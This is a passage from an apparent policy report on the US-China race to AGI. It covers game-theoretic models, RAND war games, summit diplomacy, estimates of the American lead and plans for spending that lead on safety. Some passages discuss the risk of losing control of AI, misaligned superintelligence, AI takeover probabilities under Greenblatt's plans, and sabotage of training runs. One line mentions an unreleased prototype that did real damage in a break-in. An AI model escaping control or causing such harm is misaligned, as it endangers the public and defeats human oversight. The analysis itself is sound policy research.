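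If c is larger than the gain from hurrying, restraint instead becomes easier to sustain as AGI approaches. With c at 30, for example, the bracket is −14. An agreement based on commercial convenience would therefore weaken when the two countries needed it most, while one based on a shared fear of catastrophe would grow stronger.

Commercial incentives may not favour restraint, because a company that releases better products sooner usually earns more, so F is probably larger than C. Even then, the threat of reprisal can hold an agreement together. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger", under which both countries hold back until one hurries, after which both hurry for good. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that c is 10 and that each country earns 5 a round when both hold back and 3 when both hurry, while a country that hurries alone earns 7. Under their formula, restraint is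 then stable until the chance of AGI arriving in a given round reaches about 60%.

The threat of reprisal only deters a country that expects its rival to catch it cheating. It also works only if neither country knows which round will be the last. If both knew, and c were small, neither would have anything to lose by hurrying in the final round. The threat would then fail to deter cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive could therefore undermine an agreement between countries that do not fear AGI much.

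### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the prospect of total military dominance is a poor reason to race to superintelligence. They start from the premises of those who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They derive three dangers of racing from these premises.

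The most immediate danger of racing is war. A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. China would see an American project to gain such an advantage as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the AI system was finished. Good secrecy would not solve this problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not steal the technology.

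The next danger is loss of control. A system would have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive lead over every other military and every other AI. Researchers would then have very little time to develop ways of controlling it, and an uncontrolled system that powerful could threaten the country that built it.

Finally, whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China, so an American victory meant to protect democracy could end it.

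Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument in AI Frontiers, therefore claims that the worse a race would be, the more imperfection governments can tolerate in verification. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma for AI, but accepts it for nuclear arms races.

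*The Manhattan Trap* is most valuable for linking the prize for winning the race to the danger of losing control of the AI. Abraham and colleagues treat A − B and c as independent, which they list as a limitation. If the only kind of AI that could make second place ruinous is also the hardest to control, then a leader who raises his estimate of A − B must also raise his estimate of c. An official cannot consistently claim that superintelligence would be decisive and that losing control of it would be tolerable.

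However, the link does not guarantee that c is the larger of the two. Katzke and Futerman chose the payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0 as illustrations. They also describe a case in which a rational government would race, because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. Their argument is strongest if AI ability leaps suddenly. If progress were gradual but still gave the leader a large advantage, A − B could be high while c stayed modest. Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely, because rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. A president or party leader who expected to control the system personally might also not count the concentration of power as a harm.

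### Whether the race has already begun

Tan raises a harder objection. Suppose, again only for illustration, that both countries are about to deploy AGI, which is worth 50 to the first to do so and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, and each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe. A country that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10, which is −10. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −40. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. If each country would lose 400 in a catastrophe, the figures become −50 and −80, still 30 apart. Because both countries suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, making it worse deters neither. Tan calls this range of outcomes the "suicide region" and predicts that even serious accidents will not stop the race.

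The calculation leaves out the case in which neither country deploys and both get 0. Tan omits it deliberately, arguing that once a race is under way, the rival's acceleration is a given. Abraham and colleagues' model is similar, because c drops out once the rival hurries. The two papers therefore disagree more about timing than about the mathematics. A frightening accident could still help if it raised both countries' estimates of c, but only while each still thought the other might hold back.

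The evidence on whether that moment has passed is thin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues likewise cite signs that China may care more about putting AI to wide use than about building the most advanced models. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics of a ban on superintelligence point to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion in investments. A company's ambitions are not government policy, and Beijing could hide its intentions or change them. But if China has not yet committed to racing, the American government may start a race by assuming that it has.

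### Sabotage

A country that fears losing can also try to slow its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the American and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, yet the stable outcome is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Repetition can help restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but worsens the rivalry in Root's, so it would be unwise to count on experience alone to teach the two countries to cooperate.

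The outlook improves only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create the conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Katzke and Futerman start from a very different game but reach the same solution, which lends some support to both analyses.

It is less clear that sabotage would be a stable outcome. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of sabotage would deter any bid for dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. That objection seems stronger for threats to destroy data centres than for threats to secretly spoil a training run.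 If the essay is right, threats of sabotage would make the two countries more suspicious of each other without restraining either.

### How far the assumptions hold

Abraham and colleagues' model requires equally strong rivals, which the United States and China are not. Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a laggard, who may choose differently. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. Suppose that the winner takes everything and that the leader would win 88% of the time if both went at the same pace. With the paper's higher setting for technological uncertainty, its formulas imply that the leader should pause even if the laggard races, because the leader's chance of winning falls only to 78% and its victory would be safe. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 22%, so the laggard will race unless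 it considers a catastrophe more than about twice as bad as winning is good.

Pausing can make sense for the leader here because only the winner's system is dangerous. Abraham and colleagues assume instead that any haste, by either country, causes the full harm. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that the reality lies between these two assumptions, since an unreleased prototype did real damage, though far less than a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing removes all risk, which may make it look better than it is. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and their paper has not yet gone through peer review.

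Neither country acts as a single player. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace for their companies, but Washington cannot currently do this reliably because neither the White House accord nor the Super Intelligence Force can make a company stop. An American president needs some way to make American companies hold back before he can offer to do so. Elections also matter, because a president may lose the next one over a policy whose benefits take ten years to arrive. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a stable pause.

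AGI might also never arrive. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone ever builds it, the expected gain from hurrying and the expected catastrophe both fall by half, so the comparison between them in the single decision stays the same. Ordinary AI, however, becomes more important. If AGI is distant or impossible, the interim returns outweigh everything else, and governments will choose their pace mainly for the money and military strength that existing kinds of AI bring. Roussel and colleagues include technological uncertainty in their model, but in their formulas one of the two countries always wins, so in practice the uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict.

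Sarah Kreps challenges the assumption that haste always adds risk, arguing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Even if she is right, her argument addresses only one part of c. A faster race could lower the risk of war but still raise the risk of losing control of AI, since hurried companies have less time for precautions such as the monitoring that OpenAI's July tests lacked.

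The choice also depends on how much danger the second hasty country adds. Abraham and colleagues set c at the same level whether one country hurries or both do, which is why a country never gains by holding back alone in their model. Suppose instead that every country loses 30 if one hurries and 50 if both do. In the worked example, a country facing a hasty rival would then get 14 by holding back and 10 by joining in. It would do better to hold back whatever its rival did, so the race would no longer be stable. This happens whenever the second racer adds more than 16 to the damage. If two rushed programmes are much more dangerous than one, because twice as many systems could escape or because each country is more likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack, the United States has reason to be careful even without a deal.

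## How does a leader's view of China change the choice?

A president has to estimate the payoffs in these games, which means judging what China would do with AGI and how it would respond to American restraint. Both judgments depend on what he thinks China wants.

### Two models of a rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of how rivals end up at war. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each overestimates the other's hostility. Threats frighten a rival that had no plans to attack, and it arms in response. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and attacks because it underestimates how willing others are to fight. Concessions encourage it to demand more. Notes on a later Jervis article, at adambrown.info, link the spiral model with the First World War and the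 deterrence model with the Second.

According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a government chooses a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects its rival to comply. The notes add that rewards will often work where threats and punishment make things worse, or the reverse, so a government that misjudges its rival may do more harm than one that does nothing.

The effects of American export controls on chips, for example, depend on what China wants. If China mainly wants to be safe, Beijing sees the controls as a plan to keep it weak, so it has more reason to build its own chips and hide its progress. If China wants to dominate, lifting the controls gives it computing power and suggests that threats of retaliation work.

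It is hard to tell from China's behaviour which model applies, because a government that feared American domination and one that wanted to dominate would both build data centres, stockpile chips and keep their best research secret. China might also want only security in AI but expansion elsewhere. Even a leader who correctly identifies a spiral may not know how to stop it. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and distinguishes three types that have different causes and need different solutions.

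### Costly signals

A leader can learn something about a rival from the risks it is willing to take. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) models how states that mistrust each other can use costly signals, which are gestures that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

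For example, suppose Beijing is considering letting foreign inspectors into a data centre and sees a 50% chance that Washington will respond in kind. If Washington does not, Beijing has exposed its secrets for nothing and loses 4. A China that wants a calmer race values the American response at 10, so it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or 3, and makes the offer. A China with little interest in a calmer race values the response at only 2, so it expects −1 and makes no offer. Washington can therefore tell from the offer which China it faces. If Beijing risked losing only 1, both kinds of China would make the offer, and if it risked losing 12, neither would, so in both cases Washington would learn nothing.

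By this standard, Xi's airport welcome for Trump in Shenzhen is weak evidence of which kind of China the United States is dealing with. The Straits Times reports that Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, but either kind could easily have made the gesture.

AGI may make costly signals harder to use. An expansionist China might value an American slowdown at 20, because it could use the time to get permanently ahead. It would then expect 8 from the offer and be more eager to make it than a China that wanted calm. Kydd's condition would fail, and the offer would no longer distinguish the two. A useful signal would have to make cheating difficult, for instance by letting inspectors stay rather than visit once. As both governments come to see AGI as more decisive, they will need such signals more but be less willing to send them.

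### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has tested how beliefs about China and AI affect the advice a president might get. In its Two Moonshots exercise, which Smith and colleagues describe, participants spent two turns advising the president on a crisis. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and staff presented options.

In the first turn, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked Washington for direct support, saying its system had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

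RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times, as part of a series whose players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. According to RAND's Rich Girven, the series had reached 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players a run. If the six runs were typical, about 80 people took part.

Participants first had to decide whether to believe China's 12-month timetable and the American company's claim. Both depended on technical judgements that an official cannot make by reading a briefing, and the company was asking for help based on its own claim. Participants therefore wanted the government to be able to assess frontier AI, at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it.

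They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

The most relevant disagreement was about which danger was worse. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. They could take this position without thinking well of China, as long as they thought the technology was the greater danger.

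Participants also disagreed about how valuable it was to have AGI first. Those who expected it to give its first owner a lasting advantage took options more seriously if they would help American developers, even though these could make a crisis with China more dangerous. They favoured an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. How much time participants thought they had depended on how they defined AGI, so a government could decide too hastily because the term is vague.

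The exercise is good evidence that people who receive the same alarming reports can give a president opposite advice, but weaker evidence that their beliefs caused the advice. Nobody assigned the beliefs at random, and a participant who already wanted to race might have played up the first-mover advantage to justify racing. The exercise also doesn't show whose advice was right. Girven describes the purpose of the series as preparedness, not prediction, and participants in a two-hour discussion aren't risking their careers or their country.

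### Four combinations of belief

It therefore matters both how hostile a president thinks China is and how dangerous they think the technology would be even in American hands. A president can think China is hostile without thinking the technology is dangerous, and vice versa. The table shows the policy that each combination of beliefs favours.

| | China mainly seeks security | China seeks dominance |
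|---|---|---|
| **AI is very dangerous in anyone's hands** | Put a deal first, and give up some of the lead to get it | Prepare heavily at home, guard the lead, and seek narrow agreements that the US can check |
| **AI is manageable** | Trade, sell most chips, and keep a line open for accidents | Speed up, and tighten export controls |

A president who is more worried about AI than about China has the most reason to slow down. He can give up some of the American lead to work on safety because he does not expect Beijing to take advantage. A president who thinks AI is manageable and China wants only security has little to negotiate about beyond ordinary trade and a way to explain accidents.

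The case for racing is clearest to someone who sees China as hostile and AI as manageable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". If he is right, a pause would increase the greatest risk.

The choice is hardest for a president who is pessimistic about both AI alignment and China. Such a president has reason to be careful with American AI but also to fear what a careless or aggressive China would build in the meantime. Chinese goodwill can't be relied on, so any agreement has to be one that both countries would keep out of self-interest and that each can verify. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that the two fears must be addressed together. They contend that people can keep meaningful control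 over their lives alongside AI only if rival powers remain stable enough for people to build the necessary institutions.

The two beliefs also affect each other. Suppose that being firm with a security-seeking China does 20 units of harm, because it sets off a needless spiral, and that making concessions to an expansionist China does 80. Firmness is then the better choice if the chance that China is expansionist exceeds 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. Now suppose that AI is also likely to escape control if companies rush. A spiral would make them rush, which might raise the harm from needless firmness to 80 and the threshold to 80/(80 + 80), or 50%. A president who fears losing control of AI should therefore want better evidence that China is expansionist before he chooses firmness. However, if he also believes that China would be the more careless developer, concessions become more harmful too, and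 the threshold comes back down.

The table leaves out the size of the first-mover advantage, which RAND's participants disagreed about. If the advantage is small, even a hostile China gives the United States only a weak reason to race.

### Reagan's change of course

Ronald Reagan's presidency is a useful test because the policy changed under the same president. According to Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), Reagan made his name in national politics during the 1976 Republican primary by attacking détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. At his first press conference as president, in 1981, he called it a "one-way street". By the end of his second term, he strongly supported arms control.

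Meanwhile, Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in the Soviet Union in 1985. He called for abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000, let the dissident Natan Sharansky emigrate, and was flexible about inspections of Soviet nuclear sites, an issue that had long held up the talks. He also removed the hard-line foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, which American officials read as a sign that Gorbachev now controlled foreign policy himself.

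A government risks more with some of these gestures than with others. It risks little by giving a speech about abolishing nuclear weapons, whereas letting in inspectors can expose things it wants to hide. When some of Reagan's officials wanted to dismiss a Soviet proposal as a publicity stunt, he sensibly suggested accepting its goals and moving on to the details, which would show whether the offer was serious. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in late 1987.

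In the table's terms, the weapons were as dangerous as before, but Reagan now thought he could deal with the man who controlled the Soviet ones. After their first meeting, in Geneva, he decided that Gorbachev was a "different breed" of Soviet leader. American policy then moved towards a deal, as one would predict from the table.

One objection is that Soviet power was falling relative to America's, and a weakening state has reason to compromise whoever leads it. Goldfien answers with the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s, when the balance of power between them was becoming more even. But he chose two cases in which the rivals reconciled, so we cannot learn from them how often leaders tried the same thing and failed. China is also a much stronger economic rival than the Soviet Union was in its last years, so Xi has less need than Gorbachev had to end the contest.

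### What Biden's officials believed

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three ideas that spread among American officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Combined with distrust of Beijing, these ideas made chips the obvious place to apply pressure. The Biden administration had already imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China.

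The same administration held the Geneva talks and agreed with Xi that humans should control nuclear launches. This mixture of pressure and narrow promises roughly matches the table's suggestion for a president who distrusts China and takes AI's dangers seriously.

The policy may have rested on a mistaken view of China. Transformer argues that Beijing is not racing to AGI the way Washington imagined. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. Beijing's March 2026 five-year plan mentions only exploring paths to general AI. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that a country benefits from using widely, whether or not it was first. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power into one programme, as a serious state effort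 to build AGI would probably require.

The lack of a central computing programme is the most persuasive of these signs, because published plans can mislead and this lack would be hard to fake. Beijing could still start such a programme later. Transformer's article argues against the race and should be read with that in mind. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded some of the organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

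Transformer also reports an exchange that fits the spiral model. Trump's AI Action Plan, whose first line describes a race for "global dominance", came out in the summer of 2025, around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said the wording made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but it suggests how an American leader's description of China could weaken the Chinese officials he would most want to deal with.

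### Trump in November 2026

In Shenzhen, Trump called Xi "my friend" and said that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times. The same day, in his speech to the APEC summit, he rejected any global regulation that could restrain American AI. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he described AI as almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need careful management.

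Trump can trust Xi personally and still reject an international authority over American companies. The two beliefs put him closest to the part of the table where China is a tolerable partner and AI is manageable, which favours trade and light rules. That fits the "joint guardrails" he announced without a text. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, by China's account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

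But praise is weak evidence of what a leader believes, because it is easy to give and may help him get farm purchases. Goldfien avoids this problem by classifying leaders as hawks or doves from what they said and did before the rapprochement began. Trump has also changed his tone towards a rival before. He called North Korea's Kim Jong Un "Little Rocket Man" and then arranged to meet him in 2018.

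Washington tightened its chip controls days before the summit, which is hard to reconcile with the view of Trump as Xi's partner. This is partly because officials in his administration hold different views of China.

### The split over chips

Some of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. Transformer reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events have disproved. If AGI is not near, there is less reason to cut off China's access to American chips. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

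Other officials evidently want tighter limits. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times attributes the latest curbs to newly exposed divisions within the administration. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Beijing should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team.

The sides do not divide neatly by department. Treasury and the State Department helped draft the curbs, but Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, and he and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump when Trump called Xi a friend. Trump appeared keen to restrict the most sophisticated chips while letting American companies keep selling less advanced ones.

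Sacks sees China as a competitor and wants to sell it chips to keep it dependent, whereas someone who saw China as a partner might sell them to improve relations. Beijing cannot tell from a sale which belief motivated it, so it cannot tell how long the sales will last. The same is true of a restriction, which could come from officials who expect AGI soon or from members of Congress who simply distrust China.

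### Whether a hawk can sell a deal at home

Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, opened relations with Beijing in 1972, and people have said ever since that only a hawk, a leader who prefers confrontation with rivals, could have done it. The theory is that voters know less about foreign affairs than the president does. When a dove, who prefers compromise, proposes a deal, voters cannot tell whether the deal is worth having or the president just likes deals, but they can assume that a hawk would propose one only if it was worth having.

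Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested this by surveying a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. Participants read about a fictional President Richards facing a tense dispute with China over the Arctic in 2027. The researchers randomly varied whether he was a hawk or a dove, and a Democrat or a Republican. Half the participants then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, while the other half read that he had kept the existing policy.

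The gesture was unpopular whether a hawk or a dove made it. It raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by 12, compared with keeping to the existing policy. Participants then learned how China had responded. When China took advantage of the United States, they punished both kinds of president, but the dove more. When China responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk and still penalised the dove. Participants were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate.

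The experiment randomised the president's reputation, so it can isolate the effect of reputation in a way that historical cases cannot. Its scenario is also close to this report's subject in some ways, since China is the rival and the year is 2027. But an AI agreement would not involve withdrawing troops, and voters who fear AI might welcome limits on it even if they would resent limits in the Arctic. Mattes and Weeks (2019) acknowledge in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* that earlier evidence for the adage was mixed. The polls that Goldfien cites are consistent with it, since approval of Jimmy Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose.

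It is unclear whether Trump still has this advantage. Even in 2018, the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz doubted that he had it in dealing with North Korea. The advantage depends on voters believing that he dislikes compromise, and he gives them reason to doubt that when he publicly calls Xi his friend. He may have more of this advantage on AI rules than on China. Trump has opposed regulation so loudly that if he accepted a limit on American AI, voters could reasonably conclude that the danger was serious.

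Reputation has a different effect abroad. Goldfien points to research suggesting that foreign governments and publics find doves attractive partners because they seem sincere about diplomacy. He argues that a democracy's rivals nonetheless prefer a hawk, because a hawk can make a deal last. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people".

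An autocrat needs no such trust, because voters cannot remove him. Officials who might restrain him usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves. In Goldfien's theory, the best pairing is therefore an elected hawk and an autocratic dove. Israel, for example, made peace with the dovish King Hussein of Jordan but not with Syria's hawkish Hafez al-Assad. A deal between the United States and China thus needs a Chinese dove as well as an American hawk. If Xi is a hawk, the theory implies that a deal is unlikely, although Goldfien stresses that its predictions are probabilistic.

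### What a leader's view cannot change

A leader's view may matter less than all of this suggests. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not alter America's basic choice to compete with China, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press the administration for strict controls on advanced chips. Events can also limit what a leader does. Carter wanted arms control, but he withdrew the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons from Senate consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

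Companies also limit a president, and they influence what he believes. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Nvidia has lobbied in the other direction, arguing that America wins by selling its technology abroad.

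Some of these executives may well believe what they say. But a president who gets his picture of China from companies that profit from that picture could end up in the wrong part of the table even without pressure from voters or Congress. The participants in Two Moonshots faced a small version of this problem when a company asked for support based on its own claim to have built AGI. They asked for independent government expertise, which would be useful whichever policy a president prefers.

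A leader's view probably matters most for modest measures. Trump can open a dialogue or an incident channel largely on his own authority, but limits on development would need the cooperation of companies and probably an act of Congress. His friendship with Xi is also of limited use because he has only about two years left in office. Beijing has little reason to make a lasting concession in return for a promise that depends on his being president.

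## How much safety can an American lead buy?

If the United States cannot count on a deal with China, it may still be able to use its lead to make its AI safer. A country that is far enough ahead can pause to work on safety and resume before its rival catches up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China.

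### The arithmetic of a pause

If the United States were six months ahead and stopped for four months while China carried on at its usual pace, the American lead would shrink to two months. Slowing to half speed for those four months would reduce the lead by only two months, to four.

Theft makes this calculation much worse. If Chinese spies copied the best American model on the first day of the pause, the lead would disappear that day. Chinese laboratories that could build on the model at the American pace would then be four months ahead by the end of the pause. That is the worst case, since a stolen model does not come with the chips and staff needed to train its successor. China could also copy the model more slowly, without spies, through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This requires only access to the American product. A government that plans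 a pause therefore needs to secure the models first.

The United States also needs to know how long its lead is. If the lead could be anywhere between three and nine months, a four-month pause might leave the country five months ahead or one month behind. A president who relied on the lowest estimate would hardly pause at all.

### How large is the lead?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that, by this measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap varying between four and 14 months.

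In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. This figure compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, so it doesn't show that China had narrowed its gap from seven months to four. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and Google and OpenAI have both released open ones.

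Even for a single Chinese model, the estimated lag in months depends on the method. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Its lag was eight months measured from GPT-5, which had scored slightly lower, but five months measured from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored slightly higher.

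The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. A third method is to convert points into time. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the open models' average deficit of 8 points equals about seven months, not four.

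CAISI (2026), the American government's own tester, found a larger gap. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, to be about eight months behind the American frontier across five fields, including mathematics, software and hacking. DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of about two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. DeepSeek's model scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a well-known set of difficult science questions, but 44% to 78% on a programming test that CAISI had never published. Companies can tune their models to public tests, so CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to real ability. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, which eases the suspicion that an American office would favour American models.

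Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. For most of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind. GLM-5.2 did better on short tasks than on simulated attacks on a whole network, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps.

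AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and it doesn't claim that open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model, released in July, still did significantly worse than the newest frontier models.

Some of the best-known figures give the American lead as a percentage difference in performance rather than in months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% in October on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. A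 few percentage points can represent many months of work when the best models already answer most of the questions correctly, so a small gap in scores does not necessarily mean parity.

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society, gives the lowest of the estimates expressed in months. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he says that the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, but he does not explain how anyone measured it. The newest figures are higher. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported estimates of six to seven months from Epoch and three to six from Mozilla, and said that the gap might grow to nine.

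A planner could reasonably assume a lead of about half a year, with a wide margin of error. That is well short of the year or more that Trump claimed in September. He might be right about unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. OpenAI had an unreleased prototype in July, and Chinese companies may have their own.

### Four plans for using the time

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sorts the ways of reaching AGI into four plans, which Marsh describes in a guest post for the group, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Greenblatt (2025) uses similar plans in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* and estimates how much time each would allow for safety work. He adds a Plan E, in which the political will to act is even weaker.

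| Plan | Who is in charge | What they do | Time for safety, according to Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, chiefly the US and China | Agree to slow down, and check on each other | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, without a strong international agreement | Builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it on alignment; sabotages projects that won't cooperate | 1–3 years |
| C | One or more companies with some concern about alignment | Gather computing power to get ahead, then slow down | 2–9 months |
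| D | Companies in an open race, led by one that is not concerned about alignment | Leave the problem to a few employees | Little; a small team with limited computing power |

Marsh thinks Plan A is much better than Plan B, and Plan B better than C or D. His main objection to Plan B is that nobody knows how to end the race safely. The United States might use AI it controls to impose its will on China and everyone else. It might instead hand control to AI systems that could be misaligned, in order to win faster. China might anticipate either and escalate, perhaps to a world war. The two countries might still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of hostile chip production. Plan B also gives leaders an excuse to keep the best models to themselves.

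Under Plans C and D, no government supervises the companies, so Marsh expects at least one to rush towards a misaligned superintelligence. He does not think the risk of war with China would be much lower than under Plan B. He considers C and D the most likely plans and A the least likely.

He does not make clear how much safer he thinks Plan A would be. He writes that a takeover, by AI or by people, is "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B. Read literally, this means that if the risk were 20% under Plan B, it would be 10% or more under Plan A, so Plan A might be no safer. But he argues that Plan A is much safer, so he probably means "at most half as likely".

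Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. No country has tried any of these plans with AGI, so both rankings rest on judgement. The people who made them already think that alignment is hard and that AGI could arrive soon. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would see less reason to prefer ten years over one year.

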